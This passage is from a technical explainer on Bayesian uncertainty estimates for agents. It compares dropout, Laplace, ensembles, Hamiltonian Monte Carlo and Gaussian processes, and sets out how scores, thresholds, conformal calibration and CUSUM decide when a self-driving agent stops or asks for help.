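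For a stopping rule, the isolated points probably matter less than the constant spread, because an agent uses a finite number of networks whichever method produced them. It can still detect an unfamiliar input if those networks disagree there, but dropout networks may not. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) fitted a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's spread stayed roughly constant. In two dimensions, the dropout network made large errors inside a hole in the data, again with no increase in spread.

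Dropout had done better in the carbon dioxide experiment, perhaps because ReLU outputs can become very large far from the data, so switching off units changes them more. Djupskås and colleagues tested much closer to the data, where this would help less. Their dropout and Bayesian networks also used different types of units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. The researchers call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

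### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds a peak of the posterior, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$. One then measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards there and fits a bell curve with the same curvature:

$$q(\mathbf{w}) = \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{w};\, \hat{\mathbf{w}},\, H^{-1}), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log p(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\Big|_{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}.$$

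In the earlier example with one weight, $H$ is 21 and the variance is $1/21$, which is exact. MacKay used this method for his error bars in 1992.

The Laplace approximation and mean-field variational inference can both produce a bell curve over the weights, but Laplace uses the curvature at one point, while variational inference averages over the region that the bell curve covers. If the peak is a narrow spike on top of a broad hill, Laplace gives the width of the spike. But the full matrix $H$ captures correlations, so for the two weights with a correlation of 0.9, it gives the correct variance of 3.8 for their sum. Keeping only the diagonal of $H$ to save memory gives the same variance as mean-field inference, 0.19 per weight.

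The full matrix is far too large for most networks, so engineers often apply the method to the last layer only. They fix all the earlier layers and treat the outputs of the last hidden layer, $\phi(x)$, as the inputs to a linear model. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the last layer's weights, the epistemic variance of a numerical prediction is

$$\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x).$$

With 500 hidden units and one output, $\Sigma$ has 250,000 entries. A single pass through the network gives $\phi(x)$, which we can use to compute both the prediction and its variance without sampling. But this version ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers. If those layers turn an unfamiliar obstacle into nearly the same $\phi(x)$ as an empty corridor, the variance will be nearly the same for both.

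### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, each from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed it as a source of uncertainty estimates in 2017. At decision time every network makes a prediction, and the uncertainty score is how much the predictions disagree. Ten networks take ten times as much training, storage and computation per decision as one. In a variant called the bootstrap, each network trains on its own random resample of the data.

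The argument for calling ensembles Bayesian is that the posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks, which can give quite different predictions. A mean-field Gaussian usually settles around one peak, while ensemble members with different starting weights may reach several, so the average of their predictions could be closer to the posterior predictive distribution. Djupskås and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. When they combined networks with different starting weights, the spread grew in the gap, much as it did for their two Bayesian references.

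However, nothing in the training makes ensemble members land on each peak in proportion to its posterior probability, and some models have only one peak. In the one-weight model with observed values of 1 and 2 and no prior, every member converges to a slope of exactly 1, wherever it starts. The ensemble's standard deviation at $x = 10$ is therefore zero, while the exact posterior gives 2.2.

Neural networks can fail in a similar way. Osband and colleagues trained small networks on eleven points between $-1$ and 1, where the target was 5 at the rightmost point and zero at the others. A plain ensemble fitted the points and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. When each member was trained on a bootstrap resample instead, some resamples left out the 5, so the members disagreed far to the right. On the left, the targets were zero in every resample, so all the members predicted zero however far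 out the input was. Likewise, if a car's recordings from wide corridors contained no collisions, every member of its ensemble might predict no collisions in even wider corridors.

### Why a fixed random prior keeps members apart

Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each ensemble member a second network with random weights that training never changes. Member $k$ predicts

$$f_k(x) + \kappa\, p_k(x),$$

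where $f_k$ is the trainable network, $p_k$ is the fixed one and $\kappa$ sets its influence. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data. At a training input with outcome $y$, $f_k$ therefore has to come close to $y - \kappa p_k$, and the members agree on $y$. At an input far from the data, nothing requires $f_k$ to cancel $p_k$, so the members usually keep some of their random differences.

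In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this gives exact samples from the posterior, provided that each member also trains on outcomes with fresh random noise added and pays the right penalty for large trainable weights. In the one-weight example, let $\tilde{w}$ be a member's random prior slope, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\tilde{y}_1$ and $\tilde{y}_2$ be its two noisy outcomes. After training, its total slope is

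$$w = \frac{4\tilde{y}_1 + 8\tilde{y}_2 + \tilde{w}}{21}.$$

The noise has variance 0.25, so the variance of $w$ across members is $(16 \times 0.25 + 64 \times 0.25 + 1)/21^2 = 1/21$. The mean is $20/21$, and both match the exact posterior. With no data, each member would keep its prior slope, and the variance would be 1.

There is no such proof for nonlinear networks. A trainable network might learn to cancel its prior at the data and continue to cancel it elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which agents have to seek out what they are uncertain about. This is the opposite of stopping, but it also requires the ensemble's members to disagree where they have no experience. In one family of tasks, only one of $2^N$ possible sequences of moves earned a reward, and the rest earned nothing or lost a little. The ensemble with random priors was the only version that kept solving the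 task as $N$ grew towards 60. It was also the only method tested that learned to swing up a hanging pole on a cart when the agent earned a reward only while the pole was upright, balanced and centred. The result depended on $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ was small, the agents settled too early for doing nothing, and when it was large, they needed more data to overcome the prior.

Osband and colleagues also found a problem with the way many variational methods learn values. An agent often estimates the value of a situation, the total reward it can expect from there, from the value of the next situation. Suppose that the next value $Y$ is uncertain, with variance $\sigma_Y^2$, and that the agent fits a distribution $X$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to it by minimising the squared error. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent draws with means $\mu$ and $\mu_Y$, that error is

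$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = (\mu - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2.$$

The loss is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, so none of the uncertainty about later states passes back to earlier ones. A car trained this way could be very uncertain about what happens beyond a corner but confident while approaching it, so it would stop late. This problem comes from the loss, not from variational inference in general. An ensemble avoids it if each member learns from its own estimate of the next value, because the differences between members then carry over to earlier states.

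### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Gaussian processes

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior instead of fitting a simpler distribution to it. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. After enough repetitions, the accepted positions are samples from the posterior and reflect the correlations between weights. The remaining error comes from stopping too soon, for instance before the ball has reached another deep valley.

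Each small step uses a gradient over the whole training set. At 1,000 steps per sample, a hundred samples would need 100,000 such gradients, while ordinary training might go through the data a few hundred times. At decision time, the agent would still have to run the network once for each stored sample. Researchers therefore mostly use the method as a reference on small networks, as Foong and colleagues did.

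A Gaussian process skips the weights and puts a prior directly on functions. Its central assumption is that the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint bell-curve distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. If $K$ contains the kernel values between all training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between the new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, the exact posterior variance is

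$$k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*.$$

The variance at a new input starts at its prior value and falls to the extent that the data resemble that input. With the common kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and a single noiseless observation, the standard deviation is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 from the observation and almost 1, its prior value, at a distance of 3. With the kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$, however, the same formula reproduces the one-weight model, including its false certainty at $x = 0$. The inference is exact in both cases, but only under the assumptions that the kernel expresses.

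A very wide neural network approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's type of unit. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) compared such processes with finite-width networks on small problems and found that even moderately wide networks, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, had uncertainty similar to that of the corresponding process.

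The exact formula needs Gaussian noise, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes such as collisions. It also scales badly because it requires inverting $K$, which would have about 2.8 billion entries for the 53,018 motions that McAllister's car recorded. The number of operations needed for the inversion grows with the cube of the number of examples, and computing the variance for each new input then takes billions of operations.

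### What each decision costs

An agent has to finish its uncertainty calculation before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) trains a simulated driving agent that decides four times a second, using an ensemble of ten members, each with one trained and one fixed network. Each decision therefore needs 20 passes within 250 milliseconds, which is easy for networks this small. If a larger network took 5 milliseconds per pass and ran the passes one after another, 20 passes would take 100 milliseconds, but a hundred would take half a second, in which a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel five metres.

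Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so the delay need not grow. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that this may be impossible on limited hardware, and parallel passes still use more energy. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, estimates that sampling with dropout takes 20 to 100 times the computation of an ordinary network.

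Using fewer samples makes the score noisier. With McAllister's rule, a $\beta$ of 2 and a mean prediction of four seconds, the car calls for help when the standard deviation exceeds 1 second. If the true standard deviation is 0.9 seconds and the predictions follow a bell curve, an estimate from ten samples exceeds 1 second about 27% of the time, and an estimate from a hundred about 6%. Beyond some point, more samples hardly help. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 dropout passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

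In the table, $K$ is the number of ensemble members and $N$ the number of training examples.

| Method | Training cost | Passes per decision | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | About one network; up to a fifth more for IVON on GPT-2 | One per sample, e.g. 64 | Ignores correlations between weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | One per sample, e.g. 10 to 200 | Spread may not grow away from the data |
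| Laplace, all weights | One network, plus the curvature | One per sample | Describes one peak; full matrix is huge |
| Laplace, last layer | One network, plus a small matrix | 1 | Ignores uncertainty in earlier layers |
| Deep ensemble | $K$ networks | $K$, e.g. 10 | Members may agree where there are no data |
| Ensemble with random priors | $K$ networks, plus passes through $K$ fixed ones | $2K$, e.g. 20 | Depends on the scale of the prior |
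| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Very many gradients over all the data | One per stored sample | Too slow for most large networks |
| Gaussian process | About $N^3$ operations | None, but about $N^2$ operations | Large datasets; depends on the kernel |

Some recent work tries to avoid sampling. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (Amirkhanian and Huber, 2025) describes a network that stores a mean and a spread for each weight and updates them by formula, one training example at a time, without gradient descent. A single forward pass computes the mean and variance of the prediction. Amirkhanian and Huber report that this was the fastest method they evaluated, but it still treats the weights as independent, and they tested it on small tables of data rather than camera images.

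Amirkhanian and Huber also compared seven existing methods on deliberately altered inputs. The Laplace approximation's prediction error changed least on average, by 245%, compared with 4,460% for Monte Carlo sampling of the posterior. Either the sampling had not run long enough, or a more faithful posterior doesn't guarantee better predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

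## From posterior samples to a decision to stop

Sampling from an approximate posterior gives the agent many predictions for the same input, for example a hundred different collision probabilities. To decide whether to stop, the agent has to turn these into a single uncertainty score and compare it with a threshold, several times a second for as long as it runs. Even with a good posterior, a poorly chosen score or threshold can make the agent stop unnecessarily or fail to stop when it should.

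### Scores that measure disagreement

Suppose that sampled network $k$ gives a collision the probability $p_k$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average over $K$ networks. If we write 1 for a collision and 0 for no collision, the variance of the outcome splits exactly:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar{p})^2.$$

The average of $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the randomness that the individual networks predict, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The average of $(p_k-\bar{p})^2$ is the variance between networks, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For a numerical prediction, such as the time to collision, the total variance is the average of the networks' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means.

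Entropy offers another split. For a collision probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at $p = 0.5$. (The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm.) The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the mutual information:

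$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k).$$

This is how much we would expect to learn from the outcome about which sampled network is right. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and for models that decline to answer some questions.

Compare four networks that all give a collision probability of 0.5 with four that give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01:

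| | All 0.5 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy per network | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance between networks | 0 | 0.240 |

The networks in the left column agree that the two outcomes are equally likely, as when somebody may or may not open a door. Those in the right column are each nearly certain but contradict each other, perhaps because half treat a strange object as solid and half treat it as a shadow. A score based on total entropy or total variance is the same in both cases.

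*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that, for numerical outcomes, mutual information can detect disagreement that the variance between the networks' means misses. Suppose half the networks predict that a pedestrian will step one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. The other half predict that the pedestrian will most likely stay near the middle, with a standard deviation of one metre. All the networks predict the same mean, so the variance between their means is zero. Their predicted variances are also equal, but the mutual information is positive because the predicted distributions have different shapes.

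Many agents output a probability for each action instead of predicting collisions, and the same formulas apply to those probabilities. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross a simulated frozen lake without falling into holes. The agent consults a language model when the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric terms, which is the total entropy, is too high. It would therefore also ask if two routes around a hole were equally good and every sampled network split its probability between them. The researchers accept this because they think outside advice can also break ties. A follow-up, *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), used only the mutual information, on the grounds that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible. Neither score measures danger directly, since the sampled networks may agree on an action that leads into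 a hole.

An agent that learns the values of its actions can use the standard deviation of those values across an ensemble as its uncertainty score. This score is in units of reward, so doubling all the rewards doubles it. Dividing by the average value removes that dependence, but the ratio becomes very large when the average is near zero. The standard deviation also includes disagreement that does not affect the choice of action. If one network estimates a value of 50 for braking and 40 for driving on, and another estimates 10 and 0, the standard deviation for braking is 20, even though braking has the higher value in both networks.

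The rule McAllister's car uses, $\mu - \beta\sigma < 2$, combines the mean prediction with its spread. The car can therefore keep driving when the networks disagree about whether a wall is ten or twenty seconds away. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a $\beta$ of 2 means the car calls for help when more than 2.3% of them fall below two seconds. The rule can fail for other distributions. Suppose 95 of the hundred networks predict a collision in six seconds and five predict one in one second. The mean is 5.75 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.09, so the left side is about 3.6 and the car drives on, even though 5% of the predictions fall below two seconds. Counting the predictions below two seconds would avoid this mistake.

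### Does the split separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Suppose an agent knows nothing about an obstacle and considers every collision probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its mutual information is 0.19 nats. An agent that has ruled out everything except certain collision and certain safety, and considers those two equally plausible, has the maximum of 0.69 nats, although it knows more. With a threshold of 0.3 nats, only the better-informed agent would stop.

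They also object that mutual information depends on the predictions' values as well as the distance between them. Two networks that give 40% and 60% have a mutual information of 0.020, while two that give 1% and 21% have 0.062. This dependence may be a flaw in a measure of ignorance, but it could be useful in a collision alarm, since the difference between a 1% and a 21% chance of collision matters a lot when driving.

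Another objection is that the aleatoric estimate comes from the same posterior as the epistemic one. If the agent does not know how random the outcome is, averaging over its guesses does not give the true randomness. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The aleatoric estimate should have settled near a constant, but in three of four cases it started high and fell as the data increased. In another test, classifiers that had learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones received random polygons. Total uncertainty rose for both methods tested, but the Laplace approximation assigned almost all of the increase to the epistemic term, while a deep ensemble split it between the epistemic and aleatoric terms. A stopping rule based on mutual information alone would have missed part of the ensemble's increase.

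The two estimates also tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Scores based on disagreement were also often not the best at detecting corrupted images. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) likewise found that neither of two common splits fully separates the components, though deep ensembles with the entropy split came closest.

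Part of the problem is arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) examines which combinations of average entropy and mutual information, the epistemic term, are possible with a finite number of networks. Suppose nine networks are certain there will be no collision and a tenth gives a probability of 10%. The average entropy is 0.033 and the mutual information only 0.023, although the predicted risk comes entirely from one network disagreeing with the other nine. For two possible outcomes, Christensen and colleagues proved that no other set of ten predictions with the same total entropy has a larger epistemic share. They conjecture that the same pattern holds for more outcomes.

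A threshold on mutual information that worked for a small network may be far too high for a larger one, because larger networks tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues increased their image classifiers from 4 million to 41 million weights, the epistemic share fell to about 20%. Detection of unfamiliar images still improved, so a small share does not imply a poor detector. The score also depends on the number of sampled networks. Mutual information cannot exceed $\ln K$ for $K$ networks, and estimates from a few networks are too low on average.

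#### Replies to the criticism

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, accept much of the criticism and blame the attempt to fit many distinct quantities into two categories. They start from the decision and its loss, and define uncertainty as the smallest loss the agent can expect given its current beliefs. This is the variance when the loss is the squared error of a numerical estimate, and the entropy when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome. On this view, mutual information only estimates how far the entropy would fall with unlimited further data, and the estimate could be far off even in simple models with exact inference.

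*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) extends this idea to many of the measures in the literature. Each loss in a broad class produces its own pair of aleatoric and epistemic terms, so an entropy score and a variance score can rank inputs differently without either being wrong. The formula also has a third term, for the distance between the average prediction and the truth, which the agent cannot compute. If all the sampled networks make the same mistake, this third term can be large while the epistemic term is zero.

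Others recommend choosing the score to suit the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that mutual information was best at detecting OOD inputs, whereas a model that declines uncertain questions did best with a score that matched the loss on those questions. The first finding conflicts with the ImageNet benchmark, so the ranking probably depends on the data and the method. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead splits the variance separately for each class, because this avoids several of the objections to mutual information. If two networks give a class probabilities of 40% and 60%, the variance between them is 0.01, the same as if they give 1% and 21%. But variance is still lower under complete ignorance, when every probability is equally plausible (0.083), than for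 an even split between probabilities of 0 and 1 (0.25). Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, note that no single measure satisfies all five of the properties they consider from Wimmer's list.

These results are good reasons not to treat mutual information as a measure of how much knowledge an agent lacks. It could still serve as an alarm signal, which only needs to be high when continuing is dangerous and low otherwise.

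### The expected-cost rule

Whether an agent should stop depends on what stopping costs. Let $L$ be the cost of a crash and $c$ the cost of stopping, for instance in lost time. Continuing has an expected cost of $\bar{p}L$, so the agent should stop whenever

$$\bar{p} > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the loss $L$ from a crash is a thousand times the loss $c$ from a stop, the agent should stop at any collision probability above 0.1%. If the fallback ends in a crash with probability $r$, the expected loss from stopping is $c + rL$, and the threshold rises to $c/L + r$. With $r = 0.02$, it would be 2.1%. The threshold must therefore reflect how good the fallback is. For example, when Monteiro and colleagues searched for good thresholds, the search set high ones for several mid-sized language models whose advice was unreliable.

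The rule uses only the average probability. In the earlier comparison, that average is 0.5 for both sets of networks, so an agent that can only stop or continue should do the same in both cases. If the posterior were exact and the losses known, knowing how much the networks disagree would not improve this decision.

Disagreement matters if the agent can also ask somebody who knows the answer. Suppose that a crash costs 100 and turning back costs 40, and that a supervisor can tell the agent which sampled network is right. Without help, the agent's best option has an expected cost of $\min(\bar{p}L, c)$. With help, it can choose the cheaper option for the correct network, so the help is worth

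$$V = \min(\bar{p}L,\, c) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \min(p_k L,\, c).$$

When all four networks give 0.5, the agent turns back with or without help, so $V$ is zero. When they give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the agent alone would turn back at a cost of 40. With help, it turns back half the time and drives on half the time at an expected cost of 1, so its average cost is 20.5. The supervisor's answer therefore saves 19.5 on average, and the agent should ask if a call costs less than that.

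Some disagreement between the networks has no value by this measure. If half the networks gave 50% and the other half 99%, turning back would still have the lower expected loss under every network. Mutual information would be positive, but an answer could not change what the agent does.

Disagreement among posterior samples may also be a reason to stop because their average can be unreliable. The expected-cost rule assumes $\bar{p}$ is accurate, but an approximate posterior may give a badly wrong average for an unfamiliar image. Subtracting $\beta$ standard deviations adds a safety margin. Under a bell curve, a $\beta$ of 2 corresponds to a cost ratio $c/L$ of 2.3%, as if a crash were about 44 times as bad as a call for help. A larger $\beta$ can reflect a worse crash or less trust in the model.

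McAllister and colleagues varied $\beta$ without assigning costs, and measured how often the car drove itself and what share of crashes it averted. In the unfamiliar building, the version trained with Bayes by Backprop averted 83% of crashes when it drove itself half the time, and 56% when it drove itself 90% of the time. Someone who knew the costs could pick the best point on this curve for that building, but another building may have a different curve.

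### Smoothing, and errors that accumulate

Scores vary from step to step, partly because each one uses a limited number of samples. An agent can smooth them with a running average, for instance

$$S_t = 0.8\,S_{t-1} + 0.2\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the latest score. If the noise is independent from step to step, this reduces its standard deviation to a third. The price is delay. When the score jumps to a new level and the threshold lies halfway, the running average crosses the threshold three decisions later than the raw score. At four decisions a second and 10 metres per second, the car travels another 7.5 metres. A danger visible in only one image raises the average by a fifth of the jump, which may not be enough to trigger a stop.

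Even a low error rate per step adds up over a long run. If a rule gives a false alarm in 1% of safe steps, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false stop in 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

At four decisions a second, 200 steps take 50 seconds. To reduce the probability of at least one false alarm in that time to 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.026%, or one false alarm in 3,900 steps, if false alarms were independent. In practice, consecutive images are similar and false alarms come in clusters, so fewer runs would contain one, but at a rate of 1% per step the expected number is still two per 200 steps.

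Dangerous steps are also rare, which limits how often an alarm is correct. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is dangerous and that the detector catches 90% of dangerous steps. In 100,000 steps, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 90 of them. A false-alarm rate of 1% on the other 99,900 steps produces 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about one in twelve, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate must fall to 0.09%.

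Under the expected-cost rule, the agent should stop for an alarm that is right only one time in twelve if a crash is more than about twelve times as bad as a stop. Missed dangers also add up, so a detector that catches 90% of dangers has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten independent dangers.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or that the posterior is accurate. One records the scores of $n$ familiar cases in which the agent should not have stopped, sorts them, and uses as the threshold the score at position

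$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee comes from the ranks of the scores, so it holds whatever the scores measure. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that no ordering of the hundred is more likely than any other, then its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it is among the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

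To avoid accumulating false alarms, one can treat each complete run as a single case and use its highest score. A threshold from 99 safe runs then gives a false-alarm probability of at most 5% for a whole new run, however strongly its steps are correlated. The 5% limit requires at least 19 safe runs, since with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The threshold will be higher than one chosen for single steps, so the agent will miss more dangers.

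The 5% is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the actual rate for one threshold has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so it could easily be 3% or 7%. The 5% is also an average over types of run. If a tenth of the runs take place in narrow corridors, the car could stop in half of those and never anywhere else, and the overall rate would still be 5%.

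The same ranking method can produce intervals around predictions, and some language-model planners use a version of it to decide when to ask for help. Badkul and Xie (2025), in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, predicted how strongly candidate drug molecules bind to proteins and tested methods on molecules with unfamiliar core structures. The intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Standard conformal intervals did so 91% of the time, compared with 16% for intervals from Monte Carlo dropout. But the conformal intervals were more than ten times as wide and had the same width for every molecule, so they would not help decide which predictions to refer to a person. Badkul and Xie's own method, which adjusts the width to the disagreement between parts of the network, also reached 91% with about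 the same average width.

Experiments showed good coverage on unfamiliar molecules, but the theory did not guarantee it. Badkul and Xie note that the guarantee can weaken when new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration data. They add that no method can guarantee coverage for each kind of input without assumptions about the distribution.

### Sequential change detection

Some changes are too small to notice in a single score but persist for many steps. If the car drives from carpet onto a slightly slippery floor, each score might rise only a little above normal. Sequential change detection adds up this evidence over time. A standard method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

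Suppose that the scores have been rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in familiar surroundings, and that a change would raise the mean to 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, CUSUM updates a running total by

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + u_t - 0.5)$$

and stops the agent when the total exceeds a threshold $h$. The term $u_t - 0.5$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the score is after the change than before it. In familiar surroundings the term averages $-0.5$, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change it averages $+0.5$ and the total climbs.

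For independent scores with known distributions before and after the change, CUSUM's average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ steps. With $h = 9.2$, this bound is about 10,000 steps, and CUSUM detects the change after about 19 steps on average. A threshold on single scores with one false alarm per 10,000 steps would take about 300 steps. No other rule with the same average time to a false alarm as CUSUM has a shorter expected delay in the worst case.

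At four decisions a second, nineteen steps take almost five seconds, which is far too slow for an obstacle two seconds away. If an obstacle raises the score by five standard deviations, the single-score threshold catches it immediately about 90% of the time. An agent could run both rules, one for sudden dangers and one for gradual changes, though it would have the false alarms of both.

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms but will eventually give one. If we instead multiply the probability ratios together from the start of the run, without resetting to zero, the probability that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 5% as long as nothing changes, however long the run lasts. But in familiar surroundings the logarithm of this product falls by 0.5 per step on average. After 100 normal steps it is around $-50$, and it would take roughly another 100 steps after a change to get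 back to zero. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero.

Both guarantees assume that scores are independent, but scores from a moving camera are usually correlated. A car that faces a poster for ten seconds may produce forty high scores in a row, and CUSUM would count them as separate evidence. Designers can space the scores further apart, model the correlation, or choose $h$ by testing on complete recorded runs.

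### Why familiar data cannot fix the rate of missed dangers

If $U$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold, the two error rates are

$$P(U > \tau \mid \text{familiar and safe}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(U \le \tau \mid \text{unfamiliar and dangerous}).$$

Recordings from the training environment are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate and choose a threshold that controls it, but they contain no samples of the uncertainty scores in unfamiliar environments. CUSUM has the same limitation. Its time to a false alarm depends on how the scores behave before the change, but its detection delay also depends on how they behave afterwards, which the designer has to guess.

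An agent can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most dangerous runs. Suppose an agent ignores its camera and draws a random number at the start of each run as its uncertainty score. Conformal calibration would give this agent a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, with the same guarantee as any other score, but the agent would miss 95% of dangerous runs. A network whose uncertainty is lower on unfamiliar inputs could miss nearly all of them.

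Collecting more data from familiar environments does not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a related case where every training example has the input 0 and a label set by a coin flip. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the training labels. A learner could determine that bit from one observation at input 1, but not from a million at input 0. If one in 10,000 training examples came from input 1, the learner would need on the order of 10,000 examples before they made much difference. Young also proves that, under one kind of training, an ensemble's disagreement about input 1 falls to zero while the true uncertainty remains. Similarly, everything the car has recorded could be consistent with two unfamiliar buildings, one where its score rises before crashes and one where it stays low.

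The rate of missed dangers therefore has to be estimated from tests in dangerous situations outside the training environment, or from an assumption about how the score behaves there. Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly say that model uncertainty in general needs checking against some external source of truth. Such tests can take a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 10% of dangers, it would have to catch all 29 of 29 independent dangers. If one step in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 29 takes about 29,000 steps of driving, and the result applies only to dangers like those in the test.

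## Whether exact Bayesian uncertainty must rise on unfamiliar inputs

Data recorded in familiar places cannot show how an uncertainty score behaves in unfamiliar ones, so using the score to stop an agent requires some general reason to expect it to rise there. Approximation can prevent that rise, since a mean-field posterior can understate the uncertainty between clusters of data. But even an exact posterior's uncertainty on an unfamiliar input depends on the prior, and under many ordinary priors it need not be high.

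### Why the posterior contains no model of normal inputs

The car's network predicts collisions from images. It does not predict which images the camera will produce. Suppose that the designer adds a second model for that, with its own parameters $\phi$, and that the priors on $\mathbf{w}$ and $\phi$ are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\mathbf{w}, \phi \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \Big[p(\mathbf{w})\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \mathbf{w})\Big]\Big[p(\phi)\prod_i p(x_i \mid \phi)\Big].$$

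The first bracket is, up to a constant, the ordinary posterior over the network's weights, and it does not contain $\phi$. So even if the second model learned that black ceilings never occur, the collision predictions under a black ceiling would not become less certain.

The training inputs still matter, because each example restricts the function at that input. How far the restriction extends to other inputs depends on the prior over functions, which links the outputs at different inputs. Designers rarely choose this prior directly, and instead choose an architecture and a distribution over its weights, which together imply it.

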